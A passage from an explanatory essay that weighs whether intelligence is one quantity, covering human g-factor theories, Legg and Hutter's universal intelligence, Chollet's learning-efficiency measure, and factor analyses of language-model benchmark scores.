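Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived the idea of sampling in 2016 as process overlap theory. In their version, tests overlap because many kinds of test need the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and not because of random sampling. Each test also needs processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes. Someone with weak executive processes will fail many different problems, even with excellent specific skills, because the executive processes act as a bottleneck. In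 this theory, g results from the overlaps. The theory comes closer than Thomson's to identifying something an engineer could improve, since better executive processes could raise many scores at once, but only as far as the specific skills allow.

### Which explanation is winning?

Correlations between test scores cannot settle whether intelligence is one thing. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's model and argued that existing data could not distinguish it from Spearman's. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) showed how to fit Thomson's model to test scores and concluded that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about how the brain works.

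Following the same people over time is more informative, because mutualism predicts that a high level of one ability speeds up the growth of another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. They reported in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) that people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and that better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the changes better than a model in which g drives both abilities, and better than investment theory, in which people use their reasoning to acquire knowledge but knowledge does not improve reasoning.

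Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also used simulations to check that data like theirs would have favoured one of the other models if it had been true. Both studies are good evidence that vocabulary and reasoning improve each other, but weaker evidence that such effects produce the whole positive manifold, because a common cause could create the correlations and these effects could then strengthen them. Both studies also covered only two abilities, and neither randomly assigned people to learn more words.

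Research on schooling also fits the view that g emerges from narrower abilities. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, if g is a hidden trait that causes differences in many abilities, current evidence is against the idea that education acts on it directly. We would expect this if g emerges from narrower abilities, because a school can teach only particular skills, but we would also expect it if g is a single trait that is hard to change.

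Each of the rival explanations also has problems. Critics of sampling object that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, and that some very narrow tests have high g-loadings, although van der Maas and colleagues are not sure how robust these findings are. Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism that g is already stable at the age of three, when the abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and Kan disputed his premise. The main complaint against g is that, after a century, its defenders still do not agree on what it is. Their proposals include mental energy, speed and working memory. The explanations can also be combined, and probably more than one of them is partly true.

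### The case for g

Different sets of tests can yield almost the same g, whatever its cause. In *Just One g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave three test batteries to 436 adults and calculated a general factor from each. The pairwise correlations between the factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A person's position on g is also fairly stable over life. An overview in the British magazine The Psychologist reports that about half the variance in test scores is stable from age 11 to about 80.

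The agreement between batteries rules out the idea that each battery creates its own arbitrary g, but it doesn't favour a single cause, because Thomson's model also predicts it. If each test uses a random half of the same elements, total scores on two sets of ten tests would correlate at about 0.91, and the correlation would approach 1 as the sets got larger.

The scores also predict school grades. Roth, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and School Grades*, combined 240 samples totaling more than 105,000 students and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. With that correlation, of two students picked at random, the one with the higher intelligence score has the better grades about 68 percent of the time.

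Textbooks long quoted a correlation of 0.51 between test scores and job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the narrow range of people employers hire, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. At that correlation, the higher scorer of two workers would be the better performer about 60 percent of the time. That is useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but performance also depends a great deal on experience, motivation, other abilities and luck.

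A score can also predict outcomes without measuring a single cause. Shalizi imagines a score that combines intelligence, physical fitness and good looks. All three probably help people succeed, so the combined score might predict success better than intelligence alone, but nobody would conclude that it measured one underlying thing.

### Gould and Gardner

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, meaning that they treated a mathematical abstraction as a thing in the head. He also argued that a factor whose existence depends on the analyst's choice is hardly a discovery about the brain. A table of correlations determines how much variation a set of factors can describe, but the analyst can choose how to divide that variation among them, a step called rotation. Spearman's division gives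 a large g. In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Thurstone chose a division with separate factors for verbal, numerical, spatial and other abilities, and g disappeared.

Defenders replied that g reappears at a higher level of the analysis. Thurstone's factors fit the data best when the analyst allows them to correlate. The correlations are positive, and a factor analysis of the factors produces g again. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arrived at a hierarchy with g at the top and about eight broad abilities below it. This is a convincing answer to the claim that rotation abolishes g, but it doesn't show that g is a real thing rather than a statistical summary, because positive correlations among the factors guarantee a general factor at the next level, just as positive correlations among the tests do. Many defenders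 of g would accept this and say that they use it as a summary that predicts well.

The psychologist Howard Gardner objected that the tests were too narrow. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other features of nature. He relied less on correlations than on brain injuries that destroy one ability and leave others intact, and on prodigies who excel in a single field.

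Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006), in *Beyond g*, gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on a general factor, while the bodily tests had much lower loadings. Gardner answered that the researchers had used conventional tests, which require verbal and logical skill whatever they are meant to measure. He may be partly right, but his objection leaves his theory without a test that he would accept. The results suggest that the positive manifold covers most abilities that people ordinarily call intellectual and is weaker for physical skills.

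The brain injuries Gardner cites show that separate abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. This is compatible with g, because we can't tell from a correlation across many people how any one of their brains is organised.

### Differences between people

A pattern across people can differ from what happens within one person. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual will make more mistakes. A correlation between people describes how they differ from one another, so it can't be calculated for a single person.

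*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used adult intelligence test, describes how the theory of general intelligence treats g, a result about differences between people, as an ability that each person uses on every task. Van der Maas and colleagues say it is a mistake to infer a single module in the brain from a single factor. David Wechsler, who designed the original version of the test, did not make this mistake. Jensen (1984), a leading defender of g, quotes Wechsler's view that g is "not an ability at all, but a property of the mind".

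Suppose 1,000 phones of the same model differ only in battery wear, and the software slows down phones with worn batteries. Scores on tests of games, maps and photo editing would correlate strongly, and a factor analysis would find one large general factor, battery wear. The factor would be real and would predict performance, but we would learn nothing from it about the chip and software that run these tasks, because they are the same in every phone. A new battery wouldn't let a phone do anything that other phones of that model can't. Human g may be partly like this, since people share one brain design and differ in health, development and experience. Anything that all people have to the same degree contributes nothing to g, however important it is for thinking.

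Even among people, g doesn't put everyone in a single order. If scores on four tests are normally distributed and all correlate at 0.5, one of two randomly chosen people will beat the other on every test 40 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if the tests were unrelated. In the other 60 percent of pairs, each person does better on at least one test, and who ranks higher overall can depend on how the tests are weighted. With ten such tests, the 40 percent falls to about 18 percent.

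Comparisons with other species or with machines are harder still. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a human population, in which the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. An IQ of 900 would be 53 standard deviations above the average. Nobody is that far above average, so no test could be calibrated at that level.

The weights have the same limitation. Shalizi did a factor analysis of car models and found that the leading factor was roughly size, with positive loadings on price, weight, horsepower and wheelbase. That factor is useful for comparing cars, but not for comparing a car with a boat, which has no wheelbase. Similarly, the weights that define g come from how human abilities vary together, and a machine can be excellent at arithmetic without the other abilities that usually go with it in people. Researchers could look for a positive manifold among AI models,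 but any general factor they found would describe differences between those models, and they would need separate evidence that it was related to human g.

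## Can intelligence be defined as one number for any agent?

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it can't place a person, a dog and a machine on one scale. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence in terms that fit anything able to act. Each of their definitions produces a number by combining results from many tasks, but somebody has to choose how much each task counts.

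### A score over every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most ambitious attempt to define intelligence as one number for any agent. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and guess differently. Almost any puzzle, game or job fits this form, because the environment's rules determine what earns a reward.

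The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, treated as a rule that gives its next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays more than 1 in total reward.
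- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although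 the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. A world can be enormously complicated and still pay the full reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter worked out how some agents would rank. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation does better, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. It also outranks the chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess, because the measure gives little weight to environments as complex as chess. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank, but they suggested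 that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

A high Υ score is not quite what forecasters of an intelligence explosion mean by high intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start out with knowledge of Earth do better on Earth than AIXI does. Skill at driving on Earth or designing computer chips barely affects Υ, because each is only one complex environment among infinitely many.

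The scale also has a maximum score of 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention a choice of weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of one half. With those weights, no agent could be twice as intelligent as the random one, and an agent that started at one half could improve its score by 10 percent at most seven times. A forecaster could rescale the measure, for example by counting each halving of the distance to the best possible score as a doubling of intelligence. Growth could then continue forever, which illustrates Chalmers's concession about rescaled measures.

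### The choice of reference machine

No computer can calculate Υ, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Knowing that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that run for a very long time and may never finish, and there is no general method for telling which ones will finish.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. If "random" meant passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Mathematicians therefore define randomness as the absence of any regularity and accept that they can only test for it imperfectly. Researchers could likewise estimate Υ from a sample of environments, using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test for people on related principles.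 One item is to find the letter after a, d, g, j (m, complexity 9), and a harder one is to find the letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x (g, complexity 12).

The dependence on a reference machine is a more serious problem. The same environment can have a short description on one computer and a longer one on another. The difference is at most the length of a program that lets one computer run the other's programs. But if that program is 10 bits long, an environment's complexity can change by up to 10 bits, and its weight by a factor of up to 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple.

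Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how large the effect could be. Suppose we build AIXI using one reference machine and note its first action. We can then describe an environment where that action earns nothing forever and any other first action earns the full reward forever. A program can describe this environment, so some other reference machine gives it 99.9 percent of the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can also score as close to the maximum as we like with the right choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

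Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are unnatural, but some are close to the original. One of them makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule for as long as it can expect a reward above 0.001 from doing so, and this machine needs no more than 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. Requiring all reference machines to have short translators would limit the problem, but somebody would still have to choose the machine to translate from. An attempt to identify a natural one, by looking for machines that other machines can easily simulate, failed because the mathematics had no solution.

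*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) doesn't accept Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. That objection seems right to me when it comes to the importance of tasks.

Simplicity is a good guide for choosing between explanations of the same data, but it doesn't follow that success in a simple world matters more than success in a complicated one. The formula shows that a single number can be defined for any agent, but it gives no reason to prefer that number to the many others that different weights would produce.

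### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to challenge the idea of general intelligence more directly. They proved that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose a rule has to predict the third of three coin flips from the first two, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After two heads, the third flip is heads in one of the two remaining sequences and tails in the other, so either prediction is right half the time. The same holds after any other first two flips, so no rule can beat guessing.

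The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that a problem-solving method makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, just as a human is in being human, and he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days.

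Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main point is that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds where past events are no evidence about future ones. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a million times will probably land heads again. Someone who considered all sequences equally likely would still put the odds at 50–50 after a thousand heads in a row, and would never learn anything.

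A rule that expects some order can learn. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads, after *M* heads and *N* tails, at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. Yudkowsky uses this rule to show how one method can be more general than another:

- A rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73 percent is ideal for one particular coin.
- Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also adapts to coins with other biases.
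- A person can spot a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.
- Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every pattern a program can generate, is more general than a person, although nobody could run it in practice.

This is a convincing answer to the argument from the theorem. Legg and Hutter had made the same point more briefly, and their formula doesn't weight environments equally. Yudkowsky also has a reasonable answer to the octopus example. People can walk on the Moon and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did, and he expects they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control panel.

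However, an orderly world still contains many kinds of task, and we can't tell from its orderliness how much each should count. Yudkowsky calls his ranking informal and applies it only to large differences. Even among his coin rules, the more general one isn't better at everything, since the 73 percent rule beats Laplace's on the first few flips of the coin it was made for.

### How efficiently a system learns

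Two years after the essay, Chollet proposed his own measure of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to measuring skill, because developers can raise a system's skill without making it any better at handling new problems. They can build in knowledge of the task, as the programmers of Deep Blue did, or supply more training data. In the extreme case, a program could play a video game superbly by storing the right move for a dense sample of all the game's situations and looking up the nearest match.

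His real example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience. The definition also accounts for the range of tasks the system can learn and how much those tasks differ from anything it or its developers had prepared for. By this standard, a system could know more than any educated adult and still rank low. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable toward the definition but expresses doubt that everything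 people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

Legg and Hutter had already rejected part of this approach. They include how quickly an agent learns from experience in their definition, but not how much computing it needs. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not be a reason to call it more intelligent.

The disagreement matters for forecasts. A program trained on an enormous library might design better chips than one trained on a single textbook, even if the second learned far more from each page. Someone forecasting what machines will be able to do may care more about the chips. But stored examples are of limited use on a problem nobody has solved before, so Chollet's kind of efficiency becomes more important for such problems.

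Efficiency also has to be measured in terms of something. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest in a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's definition, considers data, time, computing power and risk. It then makes the "opinionated decision" to use one number, the number of actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar environment, compared with humans. Ranking systems by cost could give very different results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The choice of tasks is also a problem, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

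### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no choice of tasks and weights will solve this problem. They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, in which intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are many possible goals and environments, and they see only arbitrary ways to sort them into types or to decide how much each type counts. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

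Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, so a measure of intelligence that ignores vision leaves out a large part of what human brains do. Including vision requires deciding how much it counts compared with solving verbal puzzles. Weighting tasks by how much people value them builds in a human point of view. Some other creature might design a measure that counts detecting electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in one's head, neither of which people can do.

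Their argument is strong against the idea that there is one true amount of intelligence, but weaker against useful measures of it. A consumer price index combines the cost of bread, rent and bus travel, weighted by what households spend on each. Different weights would give a different rate of inflation, but the index is still informative about people's cost of living. Similarly, someone interested in how much office work machines can do could weight tasks by the hours that office workers spend on them. The result would be a good measure of ability at office work, but a poor guide to how well the same machines would run a farm.

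How much the choice of weights matters also depends on how strongly abilities correlate in practice. If every system that was better at one task was also better at the others, most reasonable weights would give the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and the intelligence of AI systems "strange". The more an intelligence resembles ours, the more familiar it is, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. A strange intelligence combines abilities far above the human level with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions yet confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people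 but don't show that people lack intelligence. They conclude that a single bizarre failure and a high IQ test score are both poor evidence of whether a system has broad abilities.

They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures. This doesn't follow from the argument about weights, because a machine could have a very unfamiliar mixture of abilities and still be better than humans at even its weakest ones.

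### Measuring generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. They observe that a language model with a higher score on Chollet's puzzles doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. In their view, researchers can measure how well a model performs on average across the tasks it might face, without assuming that a hidden trait explains its successes or that a fixed set of tasks reveals that trait.

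This avoids a dispute about what intelligence really is, but the average still depends on how each task is weighted, which here means how likely it is. In one of their thought experiments, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. A robot that is excellent at polo and poor at the other two will look capable if polo comes up often and incapable if it rarely does.

Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide important differences. Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10. One system solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both succeed half the time, but the first is much more predictable. To capture this, the researchers define generality as 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across difficulty levels. By this measure, the first system is twice as general as the second.

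The formula gives a system that solves only tasks up to difficulty 1 about 32 times the generality of a system that solves every task up to difficulty 10, because the first system's spread is very small. We therefore need two numbers, generality and average performance. The formula also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system, which is doubtful given strange intelligences. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator.

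### When the weights don't matter

Some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. Suppose three systems take tests in proving theorems, negotiating and planning:

| System | Proofs | Negotiation | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 50 | 63.3 | 62 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 60 | 80 | 86 |

With equal weights, B ranks above A. If proofs count for 0.6 and the other tasks for 0.2 each, A ranks above B. We can't derive the weights from the scores, so the scores alone don't determine whether A or B is smarter. C dominates both, meaning it scores higher on every task, so it ranks first under any positive weights.

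Dominance also holds when examiners change how they mark the tests, as long as the order of scores within each task stays the same. Suppose they mark proofs more harshly, so that B's 60 becomes 40 while A keeps 90 and C keeps 95. C still dominates both A and B, but B's equally weighted average falls to 56.7, now below A's. Ranking agents by their averages therefore makes sense only if the gaps between scores are meaningful.

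People who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on limits to them, which can settle more comparisons. A ranks above B whenever proofs count for more than four thirds as much as negotiation. If everyone agrees that proofs matter at least twice as much as negotiation, they can all rank A above B.

Whether one agent dominates another depends on which tasks are included. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, one environment leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second none, and another environment does the reverse. "Smarter than" therefore makes sense only for a limited set of tasks. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine meets this condition because it refers to the intellectual activities of human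 beings.

Because C dominates A on an agreed list of tasks, we can say that C is smarter than A without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, but we can't say how much smarter. C's lead is 20 points with equal weights and 14 with the other set, and it could be anything between 5 and 45 points, depending on the weights. "Twice as intelligent" therefore still has no fixed meaning. Whether an intelligence explosion requires one is a separate question.

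Dominance is also useful only if it is fairly common, which depends on how strongly abilities correlate, as with human test scores. If scores on 20 tasks were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would dominate the other about once in 500,000 pairs.

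## Do the abilities of AI models rise and fall together?

Language models that score well on one test usually score well on others. Researchers study this pattern with the methods psychologists use on human test scores, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test. They usually find one large general factor. It tends to be larger than the human one but is harder to interpret, because models differ from one another far more than people do. In one early sample, the largest model had about 1,300 times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest.

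### Three factors, then one

Burnell and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt, with 29 models released between June 2021 and January 2023. Scores on their 34 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, according to Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension.

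This is weak evidence for three separate abilities. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so the three overlapped a good deal. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of an AI model's size. The study had more tasks than AI models, and the three-factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few AI models.

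Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample of 591 models, left after removing near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. They first tried to sort the benchmarks into abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with a general factor and one narrower factor, for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, fit better. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6 percent of the variance. An AI model's size accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in scores on the general factor.

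Even a factor this large need not be intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says that Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe the models in terms of achievement because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems. This resembles Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

### Newer and larger samples

The general factor still appears on harder tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmarks include tests of science, mathematics, programming, following instructions and working with long documents. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance in scores, and a standard check for the number of factors did not support adding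 a second.

The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for a test of graduate-level science. One programming test had a loading of 0.93. Multiplying the science and programming loadings gives an expected correlation of about 0.87 between the two tests, which is higher than any correlation in Spearman's table of school subjects.

The loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between tests, which is high enough to make dominance fairly common. If ten normally distributed scores all correlate at that level, one of two randomly chosen models will beat the other on every test about 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent if the tests were unrelated. A single score, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, can therefore rank models that are far apart without much dispute about how to weight the tests.

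Bigger samples also reveal smaller patterns besides the general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) analysed two versions of a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The first version had 3,792 models and the second had 1,543, and each version used six benchmarks. In both versions, all the benchmarks loaded positively on one factor. But one factor alone fitted the first version badly. A common measure of misfit, which should be below 0.08, was 0.30.

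Federiakin improved the fit by allowing some pairs of benchmarks to have leftover correlations, meaning correlations that the general factor doesn't explain. Two stood out on the first leaderboard:

- A test of broad knowledge and a test of school mathematics had a leftover correlation of 0.40. The knowledge test includes mathematical and scientific questions, so this is easy to understand.
- A test of common sense and a test that invites popular misconceptions had a leftover correlation of −0.56. A model that is good at guessing what people would usually say may also be more likely to repeat their mistakes.

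Even with both added, the misfit was still 0.21. On the second leaderboard, adding four or five leftover correlations gave a good fit, but some of them changed when Federiakin corrected the scores for guessing. He had also added them one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved the fit most, which can pick up chance patterns in the data. The general factor is therefore much better established than any particular exception to it.

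### The effect of compute

Neither of these analyses adjusts for model size or training compute, and differences in compute can raise the correlation between abilities. Suppose each of two abilities is the sum of a shared term, which depends on training compute, and independent noise. Across all models, the shared term has a variance of 4 and each noise term a variance of 1. Each ability then has a variance of 5, of which 4 is shared, so the two correlate at 4/5, or 0.8.

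If we take only models trained with similar amounts of compute, so that the shared term has a variance of 0.25, each ability has a variance of 1.25 and the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The correlation is lower only because these models vary less in compute. Compute still affects the abilities in the same way, and each model works as it did before.

The general factor also shrinks as the correlation between tests falls. With two tests that correlate at *r*, the first principal component explains (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance, so its share drops from 90 to 60 percent when *r* drops from 0.8 to 0.2. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.2, one model would outscore the other on every test in only about 4 percent of random pairs. It is therefore much easier to say which of two models is better overall when one was trained with a thousand times as much compute than when rival companies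 trained both on similar budgets.

Kearns measured how much of the correlation in real data disappears after adjusting for size. He used 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, interpreting logical formulas and keeping track of objects that people swap. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list. The lowest was 0.11, between judging whether statements about sport are plausible and working out who is lying.

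Size predicted between 12 and 52 percent of the variance between models, depending on the task. After Kearns removed its estimated effect, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about three quarters of its original value, and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. A single cause would have to account for about 64 percent of the variance on a typical task to explain the original correlation completely, and size accounted for at most 52 percent on any task.

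However, Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, not for compute. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text may do better than a larger one trained on less. Some of the remaining 0.48 may therefore still come from compute. The rest could come from better data or training methods.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. In his simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. When he included size and allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve, that factor split into three main ones, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 percent. But the shares were nearly the same when he used the curve without size, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The split therefore seems to come from the curve, and it can't show that size was responsible for the general factor.

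Each of the three factors rises with model size, but at a different stage. The first, which covers simple counting and reading tables, improves in fairly small models. The second, which covers sarcasm and judgements about causes, starts to improve later. The third, which covers tasks with many steps, appears mostly in the largest models. If this is right, the same cause can raise several abilities at different stages, and someone who compared two small models might conclude that size has no effect on the third group of tasks.

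### Did the general factor fall?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, tracked the general factor over time. He collected scores for 39 well-known models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 percent of the scores he wanted existed. Only 19 models had results on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For those 19, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance in their scores.

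A large part of this reflects progress over time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the test. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend for release date, the first component still explained 77 percent of the remaining variance, and all ten correlations between pairs of tests were still positive, with an average of 0.71. So a model that scores well for its release date on one test tends to do the same on the others.

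The "fall" in his title refers to how much the tests have in common. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance. Among seven released in the following six months, it explained 77 percent, although the average score had risen from 59 to 80 percent. Using only four tests, he could add a third period, from September 2024 onwards, when the share was 64 percent, but that figure comes from just four models.

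Krakauer thinks companies built the first group of models in the same way, by training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. This is plausible, since companies did start to train some models to reason at length before answering. But there may be a simpler explanation. As in the worked example, the first component's share would fall if the later models were closer together in overall ability, even if no company had specialised. The first period was about twice as long as the second, and the later models were closer to the maximum scores, so they probably had less room to differ. Krakauer argues that date can't explain the fall, because all the models in one period are about the same age. But the spread in ability could still differ between the periods, because companies release small, cheap models and large, expensive ones in the same months.

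The evidence for a second factor is even weaker. Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large a second factor would appear by chance. In the seven analyses where he could do this, the real second factor was never larger than chance would produce. There were signs of a second factor only in the last four models, where he couldn't run the check, and he calls that result provisional.

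Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations become negative once he removes the first component, and he takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But removing the component creates most of that pattern. It leaves scores whose weighted sum is zero for every model, so a model that is above average on some must be below average on others. With five equally weighted tests that vary equally, the leftover correlations must average −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. Federiakin's figure of −0.56 is better evidence of a trade-off, because his method doesn't force the leftover correlations to be negative and his sample was far larger.

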